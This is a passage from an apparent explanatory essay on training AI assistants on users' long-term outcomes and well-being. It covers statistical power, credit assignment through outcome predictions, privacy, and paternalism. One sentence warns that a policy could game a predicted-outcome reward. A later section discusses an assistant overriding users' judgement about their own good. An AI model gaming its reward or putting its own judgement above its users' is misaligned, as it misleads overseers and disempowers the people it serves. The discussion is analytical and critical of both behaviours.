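These measures are also noisy. By the rule of thumb used earlier for faint cues, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD in health between two groups takes 2 × (2.8 / 0.05)², or about 6,300 people per group. If that difference builds up evenly over 20 conversations, each conversation contributes 0.0025 SD, and detecting the effect of one would take about 2.5 million people per group. Adjusting for people's initial health, as Kirk and colleagues did, reduces these numbers, but not nearly enough to measure the effect of one sympathetic sentence.

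It is hard to trace a result to a particular reply, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Nie and colleagues found that users assign credit badly themselves when it comes to clarifying questions. A model that predicts outcomes can assign it more sensibly. Suppose the predicted chance that a user finishes the report is 50% at the start, 65% after a clarifying question and 60% after a muddled explanation. The question gets 15 points and the explanation gets minus 5. If the user does finish, the last step gets the remaining 40. The total is 50 points, the outcome (100) minus the starting prediction, whatever the predictions in between. Errors in those in-between predictions can misplace credit within a conversation, but they can't make a bad conversation score higher than a good one with the same starting prediction.

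This guarantee depends on measuring the real outcome at the end. Anderson and colleagues make the related point that such methods help distribute credit but don't specify the goal. Without real outcomes, the final prediction becomes the reward, and the policy can learn to raise it in the same ways as any other score.

Measuring effects on people's lives also intrudes on their privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept this and propose that developers collect only a little information, from people who consent. Those people may differfrom the people who most need protection. Anderson and colleagues add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention without checking how this affects people's lives.

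### Deciding what is good for someone

Suppose the user with the report is exhausted and would be better off sleeping. An assistant trained on whether the report is finished by morning would help them stay up, while one trained on their health might urge them to stop. More data wouldn't settle which assistant is right, because their developers chose different outcomes to train on.

Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly as how much a conversation supports someone's functioning and life over the longer term. They distinguish it from pleasure with the example of an athlete who is in pain but proud of a personal record. People can still disagree about what well-being means for a particular person. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant risks disempowering users if it replaces their judgement with its own, even when the aim is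 to help. A coach who tells users what they don't want to hear could easily override their judgement in this way.

Anderson and colleagues propose that users should pick the coach themselves, see brief reasons tied to their own stated goals, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. That would protect the user with the report, who could say that the deadline matters more than sleep tonight. They concede that making the mode optional doesn't remove paternalism entirely, because the company still chooses the default, the labels and the wording of the choice.
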